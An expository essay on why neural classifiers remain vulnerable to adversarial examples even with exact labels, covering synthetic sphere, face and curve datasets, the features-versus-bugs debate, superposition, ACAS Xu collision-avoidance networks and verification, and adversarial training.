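Nobody knows the correct label of every perturbed photograph or the best possible classifier for photographs. Experimenters can avoid both problems by writing a program that generates the data. The program can correctly label any input it could produce, including one altered by an attacker, and can supply as many examples as training needs. For some programs, experimenters can also calculate the best possible classifier. If a network trained on this data is still vulnerable to adversarial examples, wrong labels cannot be the cause unless the experimenters added them.

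### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses points in 500 dimensions that lie on one of two spheres around the origin, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Each point is equally likely to come from either sphere, and its label records which one. To label a point correctly, a classifier only has to check whether the point is more than, say, 1.15 from the origin.

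A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons was trained on 50 million different points. It then classified 10 million new points from each sphere without an error. A more thorough search used a version of the PGD attack that puts the point back on its own sphere after each step. This keeps the true label the same, so every wrong answer is an error under the error-region definition. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

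In a random two-dimensional slice, the network's boundary ran almost exactly halfway between the spheres. In slices that included an attack direction, the boundary was badly distorted, and the network confidently assigned some points more than 2 units from the origin to the inner sphere. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, but it may have missed some.

Gilmer and colleagues then studied a simpler network, whose hidden neurons square their inputs. It computes the sum

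α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer sphere" if the result is above 1. Here the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation, and training determines the rotation and the α's. This network is perfect exactly when every α is between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 were in this range, so no adversarial examples remained on either sphere. After training on only 1 million points, the network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its α's were outside the range. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at 10⁻¹¹ or less.

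A network with so many wrong values can be this accurate because a random point spreads its length over all the coordinates, so the sum is close to the average α. Suppose half of the α values are 0.5 and the other half are 1.1. All of them are wrong, but their average is 0.8, so fewer than one random point in 10³² is misclassified. However, an attacker can shift a point's length toward the coordinates where α is 1.1. For a typical point on the inner sphere, moving 0.36 along the sphere is enough to cause an error.

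Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for every classifier on this task, using the isoperimetric inequality for spheres. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, 0.21 for one in a million and 0.27 for one in a billion. They trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever a network made enough errors to measure the rate, its distance to the nearest error was close to this limit. On this task, a network can therefore become much more robust only by making far fewer errors, and the limit disappears if it makes none.

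More data removed the errors only when the model was suitable. The ReLU network was trained on as many examples as the perfect quadratic network and still had errors near most points. The quadratic network also needs enough neurons. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with half the neurons needed for perfect accuracy had estimated error rates of 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one, so even an extremely thorough test would probably not reveal that it was too small. Training can also undo a perfect solution. When Gilmer and colleagues initialized the quadratic network with every α in the right range and trained it, the average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

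### Realistic images with a known best classifier

In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) built data more realistic than spheres by fitting a statistical model to each class of a real image dataset. Each model describes its class as a collection of flat sheets in pixel space, with a Gaussian distribution of images along each sheet and a little noise in every pixel. The sheets have ten dimensions for faces and six for handwritten digits. Richardson and Weiss drew new images from the models for training and testing. Because they knew the exact probability of any image under each model, they could calculate the Bayes classifier.

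Twelve of the artificial datasets contain faces, with tasks such as telling smiling from unsmiling people, and three contain pairs of digits. The images are somewhat blurry but recognisable. The Bayes classifier was right almost 100% of the time on all 15, so their labels are practically unambiguous.

The Bayes classifier can be robust or fragile, depending on how the classes are spread. Suppose every sheet has the same spread along its own directions, and the pixel noise is very small and equal in both classes. The Bayes classifier then gives each image the class of the nearest sheet. If sheets of different classes are at least d apart, an image on one sheet that moves by less than d/2 is still closer to that sheet than to any sheet of the other class, so the classifier still gives it the original class. This holds in any number of dimensions.

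The Bayes classifier is fragile if one class hardly varies in some direction and the other varies a lot. For example, suppose inputs are single numbers and both classes are centred at 0, with standard deviations of 0.01 for class A and 1 for class B. The Bayes classifier answers A only within about 0.03 of zero, because class A has almost no probability farther out. A step of 0.03 or less is therefore enough to change the classifier's answer for nearly every member of class A. The new answer is the best one, since an input outside that range is more likely to come from class B.

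Richardson and Weiss confirmed this on the images. They made a symmetric version of each dataset, with equal pixel noise throughout, and an asymmetric version, in which each class also had one much noisier component. To fool the Bayes classifier that told male from female faces, an attacker needed an average l2 change of 3.3 on the symmetric data, but only 0.9 on the asymmetric data. In these images, an average change below 1.5 is almost invisible, while one of about 3 is easy to see.

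They then trained a convolutional network and two support vector machines, one linear and one kernel, on the symmetric data. Support vector machines look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The linear machine must use a flat boundary, but the kernel machine can have a curved one because it scores each new image by its similarity to stored training images. The table gives the average l2 change that fooled each classifier, for five of the 15 tasks.

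| Task | Bayes classifier | Convolutional network | Linear machine | Kernel machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digit 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digit 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The convolutional network was accurate but more fragile than the Bayes classifier on all 15 tasks. Making it wider or deeper did not help, nor did training it on up to a million fresh images. Richardson and Weiss blame the way people train convolutional networks, because a robust classifier existed, the labels were exact, and the kernel machine came much closer to that classifier with the same data. Their explanation fits the theorems showing that gradient descent can favour fragile networks.

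The kernel machine traded some accuracy for robustness on the 12 face tasks. It averaged 95% accuracy, with only 86% for brown hair, while the convolutional network was almost perfect. On the digits, however, the kernel machine also scored 100%, so lower accuracy cannot explain its greater robustness there. Adversarial training made the convolutional network robust at only one of the settings tried, and at that setting its accuracy fell well below the kernel machine's.

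### Drawings of curves with exact labels

A million images may still be too few. Kindermans and Staats trained a network on 66 million for *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022). Each 60 × 60 pixel image shows a curve on a plain background, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. Their program picks up to 1,200 random numbers, which determine 100 points along the curve. It joins the points with straight lines to work out the label, then draws the picture. People can do this task by eye, unlike the one with 500-dimensional spheres.

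They trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network with 34 layers, without ever repeating an image. The accuracy on new images rose with the size of the training set:

| Different training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| About 33,000 | 89.35% |
| About 2 million | 97.95% |
| 66 million | 98.75% |

Most of the remaining mistakes were on hard images. Kindermans and Staats measured difficulty by how much they had to change the random numbers used to generate a curve to change its true label. A tiny change was enough for 53% of the misclassified images, compared with 6% of all images.

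The network was still very easy to attack. An attack with an l2 budget of 0.15 cut its accuracy to 12.86%. Spread evenly across the image, a change of this size moves each pixel by less than one grey level out of 256. A classifier that always answered "no crossing" would be right about 65% of the time, with or without an attack. Many of the errors were on curves with a large, obvious loop, and the misclassified images were no closer to the true boundary than ordinary images.

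Kindermans and Staats then restricted the attacker to images that their program could have drawn. The attacker changed the random numbers that determined the curve, rather than the pixels, and the program recomputed the correct label. The best such attack lowered accuracy only to 94.8%. Nearly all of the pixel attacks had therefore succeeded by producing images that the program would never draw and for which the training set contained no labels.

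The network remained fragile after training on 66 million exact labels for natural inputs. Adding random noise to the training images and keeping their original labels provided labels for the space around those inputs. The noise had a typical l2 size of 4.8, 32 times the attack budget. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were on hard images close to the true boundary.

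### Useful patterns or faults in the network

These experiments bear on a dispute over why networks that classify photographs are fragile. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, and call it useful if the number correlates with the label. A useful feature is robust if the number still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation within the budget, and non-robust otherwise.

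Their main experiment went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Alter each training image slightly so that the network assigns it to a different class, such as the next one on the list.
3. Relabel the image with that class. To a person, every label now looks wrong.
4. Train a new network on these images and labels, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The new network classified 43.7% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Everything a person can see in the training images suggested the wrong class, so the network must have learned from the faint perturbations. These must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the labelled class. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Standard training on the rebuilt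 images produced a fairly robust network.

If classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on fragile patterns that predict the correct labels of ordinary images, correcting errors in those labels would not eliminate adversarial examples. Training on correctly labelled perturbed images could help, because the patterns in those images indicate a different class from the correct label.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no such patterns. The images are the size of CIFAR-10 images and are either all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or 1. Each value has random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that checks the average brightness stays correct as long as each value changes by less than 0.9. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it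 fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changing each value by 0.01 was then enough to alter its answer on almost every test image.

The same network was robust after one pass through the data, when it had learned to tell black from white but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. Nakkiran notes that the network became fragile only when both pixel noise and wrong labels were present, as in Sanyal and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits. Correcting the labels would therefore solve the problem in this example.

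Nakkiran also found such faults in networks trained on CIFAR-10, by designing an attack that fools one network but not ten others trained for the same task. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time. Only 0.8% of the attacks worked on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for PGD, so the perturbations contained almost no useful information about the classes.

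In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues say that they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns, and they made the same concession in a footnote to their original paper. They claim that fixing the other faults would not be enough, because the useful fragile patterns would remain. Nakkiran accepts that both kinds of adversarial example exist. Nakkiran's objection to the definition of non-robust features is harder to settle. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that agrees with it on every natural input, so every dataset contains non-robust features under this definition. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is too loose, but argue that such constructed features could not have produced the result of their relabelling experiment.

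In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how much the fragile patterns reveal about the images. They built images that contained only robust or only non-robust features and used them to train networks in several ways. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, networks trained with labels on the non-robust images reached 65% of the accuracy of networks trained on ordinary images. With contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to match different versions of the same image, the figure was only 7%. For the robust images, the figures were 88% with labels and 78% with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts that mainly help when a network trains on labels. They also found that the robust images gave networks little protection against stronger attacks, which weakens the evidence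 from the other experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

### Features that share dimensions

A network can also be fragile because it has too few dimensions to represent its features separately. Networks often represent each feature as a direction in the space of their hidden activations. If there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. A change in one feature then looks partly like a change in another.

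*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of superposition with a task whose true label is easy to recompute. Each input contains several numbers between 0 and 1 for each class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. The network compresses the input into m hidden values and uses them to compute a score for each of the k classes. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct class.

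For example, suppose three classes share two hidden dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). If an input has evidence of 0.4, 0.5 and 0 for the three classes, class 2 is correct because it has the most evidence, and the scores of classes 1 and 2 are 0.4 and 0.5. If an attacker raises the evidence for class 3 to 0.1, class 2 is still correct. But the direction of class 3 overlaps with the other two, so the score of class 1 rises to 0.47, the score of class 2 falls to 0.43, and the network predicts class 1. With three hidden dimensions, the directions could all be at right angles, and evidence for class 3 would then not affect the other scores.

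When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tried. They then varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2:

| Hidden dimensions | One class per dimension | Two classes per dimension | Three classes per dimension | Four classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
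| Two | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task more sensitive to small input changes, since the two largest totals tend to be closer together. That can't explain most of the drop, because ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while six classes in two dimensions gave 31.0%. For this task, sharing dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. More labels would not help, because the network has too few dimensions to represent the correct rule.

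The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and narrowed the layer just before the output. On CIFAR-10 with two hidden dimensions, the overlaps between class directions had a correlation of 0.89 with an attack's effects on the scores of the other classes. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation fell to 0.16. But accuracy under attack was only 13.8% with ten dimensions and 11.5% with two, so removing the pressure to share dimensions in this layer left the network almost as vulnerable. Overlaps in earlier layers may still matter, but Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is a sufficient cause of adversarial examples, not a necessary one.

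Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, they showed that more overlap between features makes a network more fragile and that adversarial training reduces the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, because nobody has a way to control how much its features overlap.

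*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. A small network had to reproduce 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, from 20 hidden values. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones. However, a weak feature was only a thirtieth as large as a strong one, and by a rough calculation the attack budget was at least five times the typical value of a weak feature. The result may therefore reflect the chosen sizes more than any general property of fragile features.

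### Whether data, model or training was at fault

In each of these classification tasks a robust classifier existed, and the experimenters found a change that made the trained classifier much more robust.

| Study | Labels | Fragile classifier | More robust alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Exact | ReLU network, 50 million examples | Quadratic network, same number of examples |
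| Richardson and Weiss | Exact | Convolutional network | Kernel machine, same data |
| Kindermans and Staats | Exact | ResNet, 66 million images | Same network, trained on noisy copies |
| Nakkiran | 10% wrong | ResNet that fitted the wrong labels | Same network, stopped early |
| Stevinson and colleagues | Exact | Network with fewer dimensions than classes | Network with one dimension per class |

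Wrong labels caused the fragility only in Nakkiran's example. On the spheres and in the task of Stevinson and colleagues, the cause was the model, whose form was either poorly suited to the task or too small. For the faces and digits, Richardson and Weiss could not separate the effect of the convolutional network's design from that of its training, because the kernel machine differed in both.

The curves show that the choice of training data can matter more than the amount. The same probably applies to the artificial faces, where the attacks also moved images away from the sheets that contained the training images. On the spheres, by contrast, the errors lay within the natural data distribution, so adversarial examples do not always lie outside it.

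These results don't determine which cause matters most for photographs. The spheres are an especially unfavourable case because their points spread equally in every direction. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region that contained 1% of the images but lay at an average l2 distance of 6.59 from them. A standard network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, while an adversarially trained network with an error rate of 1.4% had them at about 5.0. A network can therefore become more robust on these digits without becoming more accurate, unlike on the spheres.

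The artificial faces are closer to real ones. Convolutional networks trained on them were only about five percentage points less accurate on real photographs than networks trained on real photographs. Richardson and Weiss repeated the comparison on real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and the kernel machine was again harder to fool than the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 it was also seven percentage points less accurate, and nobody knows whether a classifier for those photographs could match both the network's accuracy and the kernel machine's robustness.

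Training on noisy copies has worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than on the curves. One reason may be the number of pixels, because the space around each image grows so quickly as pixels are added that covering it takes ever more data. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the curve images, ordinary accuracy rose to 99.59%, but the network trained without noise became easier to attack. For the network trained with noise, accuracy under attack fell from 92.84% at a budget of 0.15 to 88.52% at a budget of 0.3, which allows the same change per pixel on the larger images. Kindermans and Staats expect that a larger version of ImageNet with cleaner labels would still have adversarial examples.

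## A collision-avoidance system whose every table entry is labelled

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers divided the possible encounters between two aircraft into a finite grid and computed a table of the best advisory at every grid point, so this is a real task with a complete labelling. The labels contain no random annotation mistakes because a program computed them. Each encounter has only a few coordinates, so the high-dimensional effects that make images difficult matter little here. Neural networks trained on the whole table still contradict it at some grid points.

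### The table

Once a second, the system describes an encounter by seven quantities:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's own heading
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically
- the system's previous advisory

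It then issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no manoeuvre is necessary. The other four advise a left or right turn, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, describe a version with five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table covers 10 times, 41 distances, 39 directions, 39 headings and 12 speeds for each aircraft:

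10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 states

The table stores the expected penalty for each advisory in every state, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. When an encounter falls between grid points, the system uses the nearest grid point.

### Why neural networks replaced it

The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) started from a thinned-out version with 120 million states, which still needed more than 2 gigabytes. They estimated that older certified aircraft computers could handle about 120 megabytes.

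They first trained a single network with about 600,000 weights, which needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They then split the data by the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to vertical conflict, and trained a small network on each of the 45 parts. Only one network has to run for each state, which made the system slightly faster than the table. The 45 networks that later researchers have studied have about 13,000 weights each (Cohen and Stricman, 2022, *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*).

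The networks learned the table's scores, not just its advisories. The system needs scores because it averages them over several possible states when its sensors are uncertain, and combines them when there are several intruders. But the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error in either score can change the advisory.

When Julian and colleagues trained the large network to minimise the squared error of the scores, it reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. They then increased the penalty for underrating the best advisory or overrating the others, and agreement rose to 90–94%. Over the whole grid, the network's advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of states. The network had trained on all of these states, so the errors are failures to fit known labels rather than to generalise.

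### Agreement with a newer table

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 small networks, one for each previous advisory, with their own tables. They separated the states where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict" from those where it is a turn.

| Network | Agreement on "clear of conflict" | Agreement on turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
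| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

A program that always answered "clear of conflict" would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, so an average over all states can hide failures where the advisory matters most. Boniol and colleagues attribute the low figures to the narrow, complicated shapes of the regions where the table's advisory is a turn.

But the networks probably learned from a different table. Theirs had 120 million states, or 24 million for each previous advisory, while each of the newer tables has 90 million. The older grid also had nine values for the time to vertical conflict instead of ten. Boniol and colleagues cite an industry standard from December 2020 for their tables, and the networks date from 2017 or earlier. The disagreement therefore includes both the networks' errors and any changes the designers made to the advisories.

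Other differences may also have affected the comparison. Each small network covers a single value of the time to vertical conflict, and Boniol and colleagues do not say whether they tested each one only on states with that value. Julian and colleagues measured 90–94% agreement between their single large network and its training table. That is a better guide to how well a network can copy the turns, but they report no such figure for the 45 small networks.

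### What Reluplex proved

Checking a network at every grid point is not enough, because it also accepts distances and angles between those points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that can prove statements about whole ranges of inputs. The program works on networks of ReLU neurons, each of which is either on or off for a given input. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear, and a standard method can determine whether any input in the range breaks a rule.

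Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex starts without fixing the neurons and considers the two states of a neuron separately only when it repeatedly fails to find consistent values for it. Fixing about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the rest. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
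|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all |
| Never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying away more slowly than the drone | 42 | Proved for all |
| The cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
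| "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score if the intruder is distant and much slower | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer |
| Only "clear of conflict" or weak left if vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left | 1 | False |
| Four rules that each require one advisory in a particular region | 1 each | Proved for all |

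The proofs rely on rounded computer arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues monitored for errors but could not make completely reliable. They later judged the 35 failures acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. But the failure after a weak left turn was a real error. Reluplex found an input on which the network's output disagreed with the table, confirming a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network.

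Katz and colleagues also tested one network for local robustness at five arbitrary inputs. They checked whether any change of up to 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 or 0.1 in l-infinity norm would alter the network's advisory. At three of the inputs, Reluplex proved that no change of up to 0.1 would alter it. At the other two, the advisory was stable up to 0.025 but could change at 0.05.

These budgets may be quite large. Julian and colleagues scaled each input to a range of 1 for training. If the budgets use the same scale, 0.05 allows the distance to change by about 3,000 feet and each angle by 18 degrees. Changes of that size might well change the correct advisory too. Katz and colleagues tested whether the network's advisory changed but did not compare the new advisories with the table's, so the two unstable inputs may not be near any errors.

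### An exact copy in a few megabytes

Boniol and colleagues used binary decision diagrams to compress the tables without changing any advisory. A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the bits of an input. It stores identical parts of the flowchart only once and skips any question whose answer makes no difference. For example, if the advisory were "clear of conflict" for every state in the farther half of the distances, a single question about distance could determine the advisory for all those states.

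They built the diagrams in the following steps:

1. Number the grid values of each quantity and write the numbers in binary. The six quantities need 30 bits in total.
2. Use a code in which consecutive numbers differ by only one bit, so that neighbouring states share more of the diagram.
3. For each advisory, build a diagram that answers "yes" exactly at the states where the table gives that advisory.
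4. Reorder the questions to make the diagram smaller. For the table used after a strong right turn, this reduced it from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.
5. Drop one of the five advisories, since it applies exactly when none of the others does, and join the remaining diagrams.

They converted the result into an ordinary computer program and checked it against every entry in the table. The programs take 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes per table, compared with 944 megabytes for the original. Part of this saving comes from leaving out the scores. Storing only the advisory, at three bits per state, would take about 34 megabytes per table, or 168 for all five. The five diagrams together need only about 12 megabytes, so the exact advisories fit within Julian and colleagues' target of 120.

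The diagrams are also fast. On a desktop computer, producing an advisory took an average of 0.45 microseconds with a diagram, 1.6 with a network and 123 with the original table. On a small embedded board, the averages were 7 microseconds with the diagram and 514 with the network.

Without scores, a diagram can handle only one intruder at a time and cannot average over uncertain sensor readings in the way Julian and colleagues describe. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021) explores a compromise that keeps the neural networks but adds a "safety net" of parts of the original table for regions where the networks are unreliable. Boniol and colleagues put the memory needed at 65 megabytes or more per table.

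### Checking the table itself

An exact diagram also makes the table easier to verify. Boniol and colleagues tested each of the ten properties from Reluplex by building a second diagram of the states that would violate it and checking whether the two diagrams overlapped. They report that four properties fail in at least one of the five tables. They conclude that some properties proved for the networks are false for the table, and ask whether the table or the properties should count as the ground truth.

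The conflict is smaller than it appears. Katz and colleagues meant two of the four rules for a single network, whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict". One bans strong turns at large vertical separation, and the other requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Both rules hold in the table for that previous advisory and fail only in tables they were not meant for. The other two rules concern the score of "clear of conflict", which the diagrams do not store, so Boniol and colleagues could not have tested the original wording with the diagrams alone. The table does obey the rule that the network broke when the previous advisory was a weak left turn.

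### Between the grid points

The table has a label for every grid point, but real encounters can fall between them. If the 39 directions are evenly spaced, they are about 9.5 degrees apart. For an intruder 20,000 feet away, rounding to the nearest direction can then shift its position sideways by about 1,650 feet. By comparison, a near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The best advisory at the nearest grid point may therefore not be the best one for the actual encounter.

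The table's advisory also jumps halfway between two grid points with different labels, so even a perfect copy of the table is unstable there. Its error-region risk is still zero if the rounded table defines the correct answer, as expected from the lookup-table argument. But if the correct answer is the best advisory for the exact encounter, the table may be wrong between its entries, where there are no labels to check it against.

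Julian and colleagues argue that a network's smoother answers can be better than rounding. In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, their large network had a near-collision rate of 1.27 in 10,000, compared with 1.55 for the table it had learned from. The network was safer overall in these simulations, although Cohen and Stricman describe it as adding unsafe regions that the original table lacks.

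The small networks did worse at first. Julian and colleagues tested them in 10 million encounters against an updated table, and improved them in two steps:

| System | Near collisions per 10 million encounters |
|---|---|
| Updated table | 1,472 |
| First set of 45 networks | 1,846 |
| After removing a penalty from the training scores | 1,564 |
| After also training on the advisories used in operation | 1,451 |

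The penalty discourages the system from ending an alert too early and creates a sudden jump in the scores. The networks fitted this jump poorly, and their errors spread to other states. The developers therefore subtracted the penalty before training and added it back to the networks' output. In the second step, they accounted for the adjustments the system makes to the scores during flight, which can change the best advisory. Every set of networks had labels for the whole grid, so the improvement came from scores that were easier to fit and a better training target. The final networks were about as safe as the table, and the remaining difference could easily be chance.

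### Collisions over a whole flight

A wrong advisory may do no harm if the system corrects it a second later, and a series of reasonable advisories can still end in a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore studies complete encounters. It assumes that the sensors are perfect, that the aircraft follows each advisory immediately, and that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. Its method works backward from every possible collision to check whether the encounter could have begun with the intruder out of range.

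It usually found collisions within a minute. In one case, the drone was too slow to escape, although it turned as soon as the intruder came into range. In another, it was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the network turned it back. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, directly behind the drone, but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. A tiny physical movement can therefore change the input by a very large l-infinity distance, which a robustness test with a small budget would miss.

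Such collisions are rare. Bak and Tran ran 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, and about 17 ended in a collision. They did not run the same encounters with the table, so they cannot say how many of the collisions the compression caused.

They also rounded the inputs before passing them to the network, which makes the network behave like a large lookup table. With positions rounded to 250 feet, speeds to 50 feet per second and angles to 1.5 degrees, they proved that the system avoids every collision if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. For the proof, they checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and considered the aircraft's positions once a second. The proof does not cover the network without rounding.

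### Too small, or vulnerable to attack?

The networks' size probably explains some of their errors, but the choice of target and training method also mattered. Each small network has about 13,000 weights to reproduce roughly 13 million scores, or one weight per thousand scores. When Julian and colleagues removed 60% of the connections in their large network, its rate of wrong advisories doubled. But adding layers beyond six brought little improvement, and the change in the training penalty greatly reduced the errors on turns without making the network larger.

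The decision diagrams show that an exact copy of the advisories need not be large, although they use about four to six times as much memory as the networks for the same table. Nobody in these studies trained a network of that size on the advisories alone. Bubeck and Sellke's bound on model size applies to noisy labels, so it does not settle whether such a network would succeed.

The agreement rates count ordinary errors and don't measure vulnerability to attack. An attacker needs a state that the network gets right but that is close to one it gets wrong, and the number of such states depends on where the errors lie. If the large network's 2% of errors were scattered at random over the grid, about 23% of states would be wrong or have an error one grid step away in a single quantity. If the errors cluster along the boundaries between advisories, the figure would be much lower, and many of the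 attacks would also change the correct advisory.

One could measure error-region risk directly, because the table gives the correct advisory at every grid point around each state. At the desktop speed that Boniol and colleagues measured, running a network on all 90 million states of one table would take less than three minutes. Neither they nor Katz and colleagues report the error-region risk.

Testing a larger network could also separate the two explanations. If it fitted every advisory in the table, any remaining adversarial examples under the error-region definition would lie between grid points. Rounding each input to the grid before it reaches the network would remove those too, if the rounded table defines the correct answer.

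## Training on hundreds of millions of images

The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which the AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether more data and computing power would eliminate adversarial examples. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, so that special inputs would look ordinary but produce wrong answers. "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power," he wrote, referring to any amount that is physically available.

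Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to correctly classify every perturbation of natural images than to classify most of them. He expected adversarial training to produce a robust network given enough of both.

Researchers have since tried this on CIFAR-10. One team used 300 million different images, 6,000 times as many as in the dataset's training set. The best networks now classify about 75% of the test images correctly under a standard attack with a budget of 8/255.

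### Labelling a neighbourhood by assumption

Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form in 2017. It looks for the network weights θ that minimise the loss L under the worst allowed perturbation δ of each training image x with label y:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ(x + δ) is the network's output on the perturbed image, and no coordinate of δ may exceed the budget. The attacker controls the maximum and the designer controls the minimum. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so a typical training step approximates it:

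1. Start from a random point within the budget of each image.
2. Move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. If a value is now more than 8/255 from the original, move it back to that limit.
3. Repeat step 2 until it has run ten times.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image, using the original image's label.

An adversarial training step with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). An ordinary step takes about as much computation as running the network forward three times. The ten attack steps add the equivalent of about 20 forward runs, and the other calculations bring the total to about 27. Many teams also use a loss called TRADES, which penalises wrong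 answers on the original image and any difference between the outputs for the original and perturbed images.

Adversarial training assumes, without anyone checking, that every perturbed image has the same label as the original. This amounts to labelling every point in the neighbourhood at once. With a budget of 8/255, that is up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ variants of a single CIFAR-10 image. A reader commenting on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out this assumption and adds that asking people to label arbitrary inputs during training would be slow and costly.

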